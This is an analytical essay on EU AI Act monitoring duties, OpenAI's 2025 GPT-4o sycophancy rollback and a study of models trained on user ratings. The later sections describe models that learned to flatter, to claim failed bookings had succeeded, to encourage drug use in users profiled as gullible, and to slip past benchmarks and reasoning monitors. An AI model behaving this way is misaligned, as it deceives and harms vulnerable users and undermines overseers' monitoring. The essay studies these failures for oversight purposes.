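The original Act required the Commission to adopt a legally binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of elements that every plan must include. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows both this wording and its replacement, which requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The amendment's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, describe the template as voluntary. Providers still have to write a plan, but they have more freedom over what goes into it.

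The amendment also postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed these sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

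Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. Both articles seem to have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that make a system high-risk and most of the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check do not apply until then.

If a provider releases a high-risk system before the new dates, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether retraining by an unchanged procedure counts as a change of design. If it does not, a hiring tool released in November 2027 could learn from its own selections for years without falling under Article 15(4).

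### A hiring tool that learns from its own selections

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants a year for an employer, and half of them have had a career break. In the first year, the tool puts forward 200 people, of whom 90 have had a break. The provider then retrains it, counting everyone the tool put forward as a success. The tool puts forward 75 people with a break in the second year and 55 in the third. The provider compares the tool's rankings with the employer's shortlists and finds 95% agreement every year, because the employer mostly follows the tool.

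Article 15(4) will cover this case once the new dates arrive, assuming the tool is not exempt as an older system. The tool is high-risk, keeps learning, and trains on its own biased outputs. The provider would have to design the feedback loop out or mitigate it, and use monitoring to check whether the mitigation worked.

Training on job performance instead of selection would help only partly. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, explains that a screening tool may have outcome data only for the candidates it advanced. If it wrongly rejects good applicants, its data won't reveal the mistake.

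One remedy is to interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Suppose the employer interviews 20 with a career break and 20 without, and finds that nine of the first group and five of the second are suitable. The tool may be rejecting good applicants with career breaks, but with such small numbers the gap could easily be due to chance. If the provider pools results from ten employers and finds that 90 of 200 applicants with a career break are suitable, compared with 50 of 200 without, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A single deployer may therefore be unable to detect the loop, which is a good reason to make the provider responsible for monitoring it.

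The incident rules also depend on comparing the groups, because otherwise the provider won't become aware of the bias. If the tool's bias amounts to unlawful discrimination, it is a serious incident, and the provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Under the new Article 4a, providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this comparison if detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it and they apply the safeguards in the law.

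### A chatbot retrained on user ratings

Suppose the earlier chatbot, whose rate of endorsing users' mistaken claims rose from 6% to 11% after retraining, learned from thumbs-up ratings. Articles 15(4), 26, 72 and 73 don't apply to this training loop, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

An employer that uses a chatbot to screen CVs gives it a high-risk purpose, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the monitoring duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be put to high-risk use. If it did, the employer could be legally responsible for monitoring a training loop that it can't see.

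For everyone else, the relevant rules concern the model underlying the chatbot. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

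Measure 3.5 of the Code, on post-market monitoring, has signatories gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. They use it to judge whether the systemic risks remain acceptable and whether their risk report needs an update. If they also run a product based on the model, they monitor the model there. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, and watching public forums. Signatories also give independent evaluators access to the model.

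According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these providers have a duty to report serious incidents that is separate from the one in Article 73. Unlike Article 73, the Code requires reports to cover patterns from post-market monitoring that may be connected with the incident, including data on near misses, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider that had recorded a gradual rise in flattery would have to mention it if the flattery contributed to a death.

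Without a serious incident, the rise from 6% to 11% might not trigger anything. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Unintended flattery is hard to fit under that description, although a provider could treat it as an additional risk. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies to chatbots, but it concerns practices likely to cause significant harm and does not require anyone to monitor for them.

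Collecting users' feedback, the first method the Code suggests, is also weak here because ratings may rise as the chatbot becomes more flattering. Comparing the two versions on the same prompts would reveal the change, but Measure 3.5 does not specifically require that comparison.

### Flexible duties without agreed metrics

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems, is an obvious source of a monitoring method. It applies to ordinary chatbots as well as hiring tools. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and when, then evaluates the results, audits itself and has its management review the findings. One control calls for a documented approach to monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the accompanying guidance, performance can change when an organisation retrains a system on production data and the system's own outputs,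 or when the data drift without retraining.

The standard therefore recognises training loops in systems of every risk level, which Article 15(4) does not. It also makes monitoring somebody's regular job. But it is voluntary, and organisations choose their own metrics and thresholds. A certificate shows that an organisation has a process for managing AI, but gives little information about how a particular chatbot behaves.

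The EU has deliberately given providers similar freedom. The European Parliament and Council argue that dropping the binding template lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. There is a good case for this. A fault in a lift shows up within seconds, while a bad hiring decision may take a year to notice, so a common sampling schedule would be too slow for one or needlessly frequent for the other. A small company may not be able to afford the monitoring that a large one can. A fixed metric would also give every provider the same target to train towards.

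One objection is that this flexibility works only if providers know how to choose, and practitioners told NIST that they have no agreed methods. Article 15 indirectly reflects this problem by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness. For now, providers choose their own metrics and declare them in the instructions for use.

The provider's choice of sample size and threshold can determine whether monitoring finds a problem. Suppose two hiring tools each make errors in 6% of cases. One provider checks 50 decisions a year and investigates if more than 10% are wrong, so it has about an 8% chance of starting an investigation in any year. The other checks 500 decisions a month and investigates if more than 2% are wrong, so it will almost certainly start one in the first month. Both providers have a plan and collect data systematically,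 and the first could argue that its plan is proportionate for a small company.

The Commission's guidance could narrow this gap without imposing a single metric. In its template, the Commission could ask every provider to state its sample size, its threshold, the chance of missing an error rate it considers unacceptable, and whether the system's outputs or its users' ratings are used in retraining. Authorities could then compare plans even if the numbers differed. But the guidance is due only three months before the duties for hiring tools begin, and providers will have to design their monitoring well before then.

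## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, before the EU's monitoring duties applied, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. The post-mortem describes in unusual detail how the company trained the model on users' ratings and then decided to release it.

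### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company did not announce it proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. Over the weekend, staff monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted, though the post-mortem gives no number or threshold to support that judgement. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

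Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This was a stopgap, because a system prompt usually affects a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many of them received bad advice from the new version or acted on it.

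### The mechanism OpenAI proposed

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use feedback and memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

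OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". The post-mortem does not describe a version of the model retrained without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time after collecting them for years. Yet OpenAI's statement of 29 April describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching its models. Perhaps OpenAI had used them less directly before, but neither OpenAI document says so.

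Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a second model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up, and used its predictions as the reward. Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, rather than from ratings of single answers such as a thumbs-up. Lambert suspects that this reward was too easy to increase, and argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will optimize the simplest one.

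The mathematics shows why a modest change in the rewards could have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the standard form of this training, in which a model should earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. If π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward, the ideal result of training is

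$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where β measures how hard the training pushes. If every flattering answer earns the same reward and every frank answer earns the same reward, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e raised to β times the difference.

In the earlier example, the flattering answer scored 0.15 lower than the frank one when accuracy had a weight of 0.8, and 0.075 higher when the weights were equal. Suppose the original model flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 10. With the same training method and strength, training on the first set of weights reduces flattery to about 5%, while training on equal weights raises it to about 35%.

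Reward models sometimes favour sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on those prompts and fell on the rest. Training with these reward models can therefore make a model less sycophantic on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

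### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Long before the update, researchers suspected that human ratings contribute to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested.

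Newer evidence is more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three large collections of human choices. The share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

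The exception matters for a chatbot that people consult about their quarrels. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values, which had the smallest overall gap.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's raters judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Lambert quotes John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, reasoning that a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to reward agreement with it. ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings are also rating answers to their own prompts. But nobody has isolated the effect in these datasets, which also differ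 in other ways, such as the instructions given to raters.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This does not establish what memory did in April 2025, because a profile in a controlled test differs from whatever ChatGPT had stored about its users. Memory is also a conversation loop, so it could have made either version's answers more sycophantic.

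### Why the checks before release did not stop it

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that informed the release decision specifically tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

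The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A user who asks for an opinion on a bad plan is not malicious and may not mention any of those subjects. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

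Expert testers came closest to finding the fault. They talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some thought this model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. In the final check, an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and these favourable results, and it released the update.

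Willison considers this the biggest mistake in the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic, pointing out that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that researchers naturally trust a measurement over a hunch. A vague sense that something is off is a weak reason to cancel a release, but it was a good reason to run another test. Staff could easily have guessed what to test for, because they had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

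### An A/B test that shares the training signal

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the A/B test measured users' approval again. This made the test less independent as evidence, even though it involved real users and took place after training.

Suppose a provider compares an old and a new model in 1,000 conversations each. In 200 of each model's conversations, the user is mistaken about something important. These users approve of 60% of the answers that correct them and 90% of those that agree with them. In the other 800 conversations, each model gives 720 good answers and receives 680 approving ratings.

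| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users corrected | 160 | 80 |
| Mistaken users told they are right | 40 | 120 |
| Approving ratings in all 1,000 conversations | 812 | 836 |
| Good answers in all 1,000 conversations | 880 | 800 |

Approval rises from 81.2% to 83.6%, while the share of good answers falls from 88% to 80%. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure approval more precisely. With 100,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference in approval would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the provider could be almost certain that users preferred the worse model.

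An A/B test can still detect one kind of training failure. A reward model only predicts people's ratings, so training may produce answers that earn a high predicted rating but that real users dislike. The test would expose these answers, but it cannot expose a fault in the users' own judgement because it relies on that judgement.

OpenAI also looked at which of two answers users preferred and at patterns of use. These measures are separate from thumbs ratings but may well share their bias toward flattery, because someone who enjoys flattery is likely to choose the flattering answer and to keep using the model. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment also rated the sycophantic answers higher.

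An independent check needs information other than users' approval. In the example, the provider could write 200 prompts from mistaken users and have reviewers count how often the model corrects them, which would fall from 80% to 40%. This would take far fewer resources than the A/B test. But averaging the result with scores on other tasks could hide the drop again. Lambert raises the possibility that the new GPT-4o was a better assistant in most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, even an accurate measure of overall quality might have favoured releasing it.

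GPT-4o could have become flattering without OpenAI intending it. Lambert attributes the change to an error in training and evaluation, though he reports that many respected people in AI thought it was intentional. Before the update, researchers had already produced manipulative behaviour in experiments by training models on simulated user ratings.

### What OpenAI promised

Across its two statements, OpenAI made these commitments, among others:

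- to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- to add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline and A/B tests
- to give more weight to expert testers
- to let some users try certain models in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it uses feedback.

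The first commitment most directly addresses the decision that went wrong, since it allows a qualitative warning to outweigh a favourable number. The last is less helpful than it sounds, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. People may well become less satisfied with bad advice once they have seen its results, but those who never discover that it was bad may remain satisfied for years.

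### What OpenAI measured afterwards

Fortune (2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy, and that research suggested a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company did change its training for GPT-5, released that August, by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal.

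On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. OpenAI also measured random samples of live responses during early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o's earlier version by then, so GPT-4o's score also indicates that the rollback had not eliminated sycophancy.

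Measuring sycophancy in live use was an improvement on asking whether users liked the model. But the card gives only relative figures for live use, not the underlying rates. A 69% fall could take sycophancy from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The card also does not specify whether OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, which would repeat the earlier problem.

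OpenAI continued to train on users' behaviour. GPT-5 uses a router to choose which model answers each message, and the company continuously trains the router on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The term covers signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potential signs of heightened attachment. Based on April's figure of 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

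Such rare events are difficult to count. In 10,000 messages, about three would show real signs of attachment, but a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand would raise about ten false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. Judging the responses is also difficult, since the clinicians it consulted about sensitive conversations agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

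OpenAI estimated that an update on 3 October had reduced undesirable responses related to emotional reliance by about 80% in live traffic. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that acceptable responses on a set of deliberately hard conversations rose from 50.7% for the August model to 97.6% for the October one. Clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement of 42% fewer undesirable answers. These figures do not contradict each other, because the baselines differ, but the clinicians' comparison relies least on OpenAI's automated graders.

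Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the newer model was significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

By August 2026, OpenAI was testing emotional reliance with simulated users whose messages depend on the model's replies, so that problems can develop over a long conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI does not consider statistically significant. The document has no section on sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

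GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, with acceptable responses falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its live experiments, so the two sets of results disagreed. It released the model and said it would investigate the disagreement. The live experiments were better evidence than the approval ratings of April 2025 because they measured the responses themselves, but they may have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, or about 500 in a million. If the share of bad responses to those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, a test with a million messages for each model would find about ten bad responses instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

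## An experiment that trained models on simulated user ratings

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. An experiment from five months before that update used ratings as almost the only training signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small chat model that mostly behaved well and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users (*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). By the end, the model was encouraging a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work. The paper's final version, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), added tests that reviewers had suggested.

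The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters and was small even for 2024. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation, which had 28 variants in total. A language model also played the users and rated the answers.

### Training on single ratings

Most reward models learn from paired comparisons, which thumbs ratings don't supply. If Dana presses thumbs-up on an answer that takes her side, the provider doesn't learn how she would have rated a franker one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a group of good answers and a group of bad ones, and the two groups can come from different prompts.

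They repeated the following cycle until ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model answers a fresh batch of users, typically 160 for each environment.
2. The simulated user rates each answer from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 gives 8.4.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and the rest are not used.
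4. KTO makes the answers in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.
5. The updated model starts again at step 1.

In step 4, KTO compares the model with a frozen reference copy. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is than the copy to give a particular answer. Leaving out the weights that balance the two groups, each example has the value

$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a thumbs-up}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

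and training raises the average value. Here z₀ estimates how far the model has moved from the copy overall, β controls how quickly the value changes (it was 0.1 in this experiment), and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In KTO, z₀ is that point.

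KTO can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and at first the model produced almost nothing harmful in three of the four settings. The researchers were surprised that harmful behaviour still appeared within a few cycles. Small differences between acceptable answers were enough to start it, and each new batch came from a model that had already shifted a little further towards harmful behaviour.

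### What the model learned in each setting

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a harmful answer can win their approval. In the first runs, all users were gameable. The table gives the average simulated rating before and after training in the same setting.

| Setting | Variants | What users rewarded | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Approval of a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
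| Booking assistance | 4 | Good news about a booking | To hide that the booking had failed | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 8 | Advice that led to an enjoyable but harmful act | To play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one conversation, a couple wanted to book a restaurant table for their anniversary. The reservation system returned an error, along with an instruction not to give false information. The trained model told the couple that it had booked their table for Friday 13 September at 7:30 p.m. Simulated users couldn't see the error, so they rewarded the false report. They tended to give lower ratings to answers that admitted the problem. The model also learned two less blatant tactics: questioning whether the user really wanted to go and continuing as if nothing had failed.

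The action-advice setting contains an outcome loop. A transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The model suggests that the patient trust their gut. The patient skips the dose, feels wonderful, and gives the next rating based on that feeling, before any damage to the organ would occur. The average rating in this setting was already 8.35 before training, so a provider would have had little reason for suspicion when it reached 9.50.

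Some of these behaviours carried over to other settings. The model trained only on action advice consistently lied when the researchers tested it on bookings, and earned an average rating of 7.68. They call all this behaviour "feedback gaming", which is a form of reward hacking because the ratings rise while the answers get worse.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, because not everyone who tells a chatbot about a drinking problem wants encouragement to drink. Gameable users still rewarded approval of the harmful habit, while the others rewarded supportive answers that set limits. Each conversation included a memory profile, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

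Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to treat the others normally. The researchers illustrated this with Mateo, an invented restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Given the same message from Mateo, the model offered to explore the causes of his anger when his profile described him as receptive to feedback, but advised him to yell more often when it said he considered the chatbot's advice infallible.

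The ratings explain why training had this result. The last column below shows the average for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Model | Gameable users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| After training with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| After training with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Encouraging every user's bad habits would sharply lower the average rating. On these figures, it would beat the original model only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise the average however few they are, provided the model can identify them. A provider that looked at ratings would see them rise in both groups, and nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the average would come from users whom the model treated well.

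The harm hardly depended on the share of users who were gameable. In the LessWrong post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If a provider has ten million ratings, 2% of them is 200,000, and even 0.1% is 10,000. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studied deliberate attacks, similarly found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

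### How many conversations would reviewers have to read?

Suppose a provider checks for this behaviour by reading conversations at random. Assume, for illustration, that the model causes harm in 80% of its conversations with the gameable 2% and in none of the others, and that everyone uses it equally often. The harm then appears in 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% of conversations. The chance of finding no case in 100 of them is

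$$(1 - 0.016)^{100} \approx 0.20$$

so the provider would miss the problem one time in five. Reading 186 conversations would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

But that calculation covers only therapy-like conversations, and people use chatbots for many other things. If such conversations are 1% of traffic, the harmful ones are 0.016% of the total, or 16 in 100,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the provider now needs

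$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00016)} \approx 18{,}700$$

conversations. On average, that sample would contain three harmful ones, which could easily pass for isolated mistakes. To expect 30 cases, perhaps enough to notice what the users have in common, the provider would have to read about 187,500 conversations.

Reviewers also have to recognise the harm. If they notice only half the cases, the 18,700 figure rises to about 37,400. They may also need to see the user's profile. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether answers were harmful in the experiment, counted encouragement as harmful in milder settings such as overspending only when it could see that the user was gullible.

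A provider can avoid most of this work by sampling only therapy-like conversations, which brings the number back down to 186. It could also ask the model the same question several times with different memory profiles, as the researchers did with Mateo. If a profile triggers harm 80% of the time, two attempts with it would give a 96% chance of seeing the harm, but it is hard to know which profile to try. On LessWrong, the researchers said that tests using each user's own memory would probably detect some of the harmful behaviour but not all.

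### Why the standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests, in which higher scores are worse. In the first, the model answers quiz questions, and the score measures how much a user's suggested answer changes its accuracy. In the second, the model comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution, and the score measures whether its comments become more positive when the user claims to like the work. In the third, the model completes unfinished sentences, and the score estimates the chance that at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

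| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that lied about bookings had the same scores as the original to two decimal places. None of the tests involves a failed booking, so they could not detect the lie. The model that targeted 2% of users looked slightly better than before training, since the tests didn't include the profiles that triggered its harmful answers. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, although nobody added this one deliberately.

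The tests did show a change when all users were gameable, with quiz sycophancy rising from 0.14 to 0.21. A careful provider might have investigated, but the score alone gives little indication that the model is now recommending heroin.

The researchers conclude that developers may need to inspect answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. That leaves outside evaluators at a disadvantage, because they usually don't have those prompts.

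Reading the models' reasoning was not a reliable alternative. When asked to write out their reasoning before answering, the trained models occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness. More often, they presented the harmful answer as good for the user, which a monitor searching for admissions of deceit would miss. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

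### Two remedies that backfired

The first remedy was to mix safety data into every round of training. This data came from two public collections of human judgements about AI answers, and in some runs it made up 75% of the training data. The remedy helped slightly in some settings but did not reduce harm in therapy talk. The therapy model's test scores did improve, as the table shows, with toxicity falling from 0.12 before any training to 0.04. A provider relying on the tests would conclude that the model was safer than the original.

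The second remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the model's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a cut-off at 2
- the general question, with harmful conversations added to the thumbs-down group instead of discarded.

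Filtering often reduced harm, but no version of it was clearly the best. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, one user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but was worried about reading so many subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

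This change makes complaints less useful for monitoring. A couple who arrive at a restaurant and find no table will probably complain, and the provider can then trace the fault, but someone who decides not to go to a festival has nothing to complain about.

The filter failed for two reasons. In booking assistance and action advice, GPT-4o-mini often did not recognise subtle manipulation, even though the researchers had told it that hiding an error counted as deception. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model became harmful anyway. The researchers suggest on LessWrong that the model extrapolated from small differences among the remaining answers. For example, if answers with harm scores of 1.2 and 1.8 both pass the filter and users prefer the second, training favours whatever distinguishes it from the first, and the next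 model may produce answers that score 3. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example would not be enough to prevent the model from becoming harmful.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to a game of "whack a mole" because the incentive remains after each fix. An audience member asked whether developers could identify gameable users and exclude them from training. Carroll considered the idea promising, since the model's written reasoning sometimes identified the trait that made a user gameable. But excluding these users would mean ignoring feedback from the people most at risk, including their justified complaints.

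Paid raters are less exposed to targeting because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A provider could get part of this benefit by leaving memory profiles out of the conversations it uses for training. That would not help with weaknesses everyone shares, such as being unable to see that a booking failed.

### Simulated users, strong cues and a small model

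Simulated users, not real people, gave all the ratings in this experiment. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly releasing a worsening model would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Such a minority seems plausible, given that Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic answers about their own conflicts. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people on lower-stakes tasks.

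This reply supports the claim that such harm can emerge, but doesn't show how often it would. In the simulation, the booking tool always failed, users consistently felt good after harmful acts, and gameable users approved only of answers that supported their bad habits. Real ratings are noisier, and many users never give any. The researchers acknowledge that measuring how often the harm occurs would require experiments in actual use. Companies such as Cursor retrain models on real users' reactions, but using that method to test for this kind of harm would mean experimenting on customers.

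Real providers also combine ratings with other signals, so a strong penalty for harmful advice might outweigh the ratings. The experiment offers only limited evidence on this, because it added safety examples instead of scoring every answer for safety.

Another objection is that the profiles made gameable users too easy to spot. After reviewers raised this, the researchers tried weaker cues, with half the users gameable:

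- When the only cue in the profile was a preference for red or blue, the model learned to target users even faster than when the profile called them gullible.
- When there was no profile and the first messages differed only subtly, the model struggled after one message but did better after two.
- When the first messages were identical and the model had to rely on the user's next reply, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

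These tests show that the word "gullible" was not essential, but they don't show that a model could use weak cues to identify gameable users when they make up only 2% of users, which is much harder. In the ratings above, a harmful answer gained about 4.3 points with a gameable user and lost about 5.4 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, a clue 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that threshold, but if 2% are, the clue has to be about 61 times as common.

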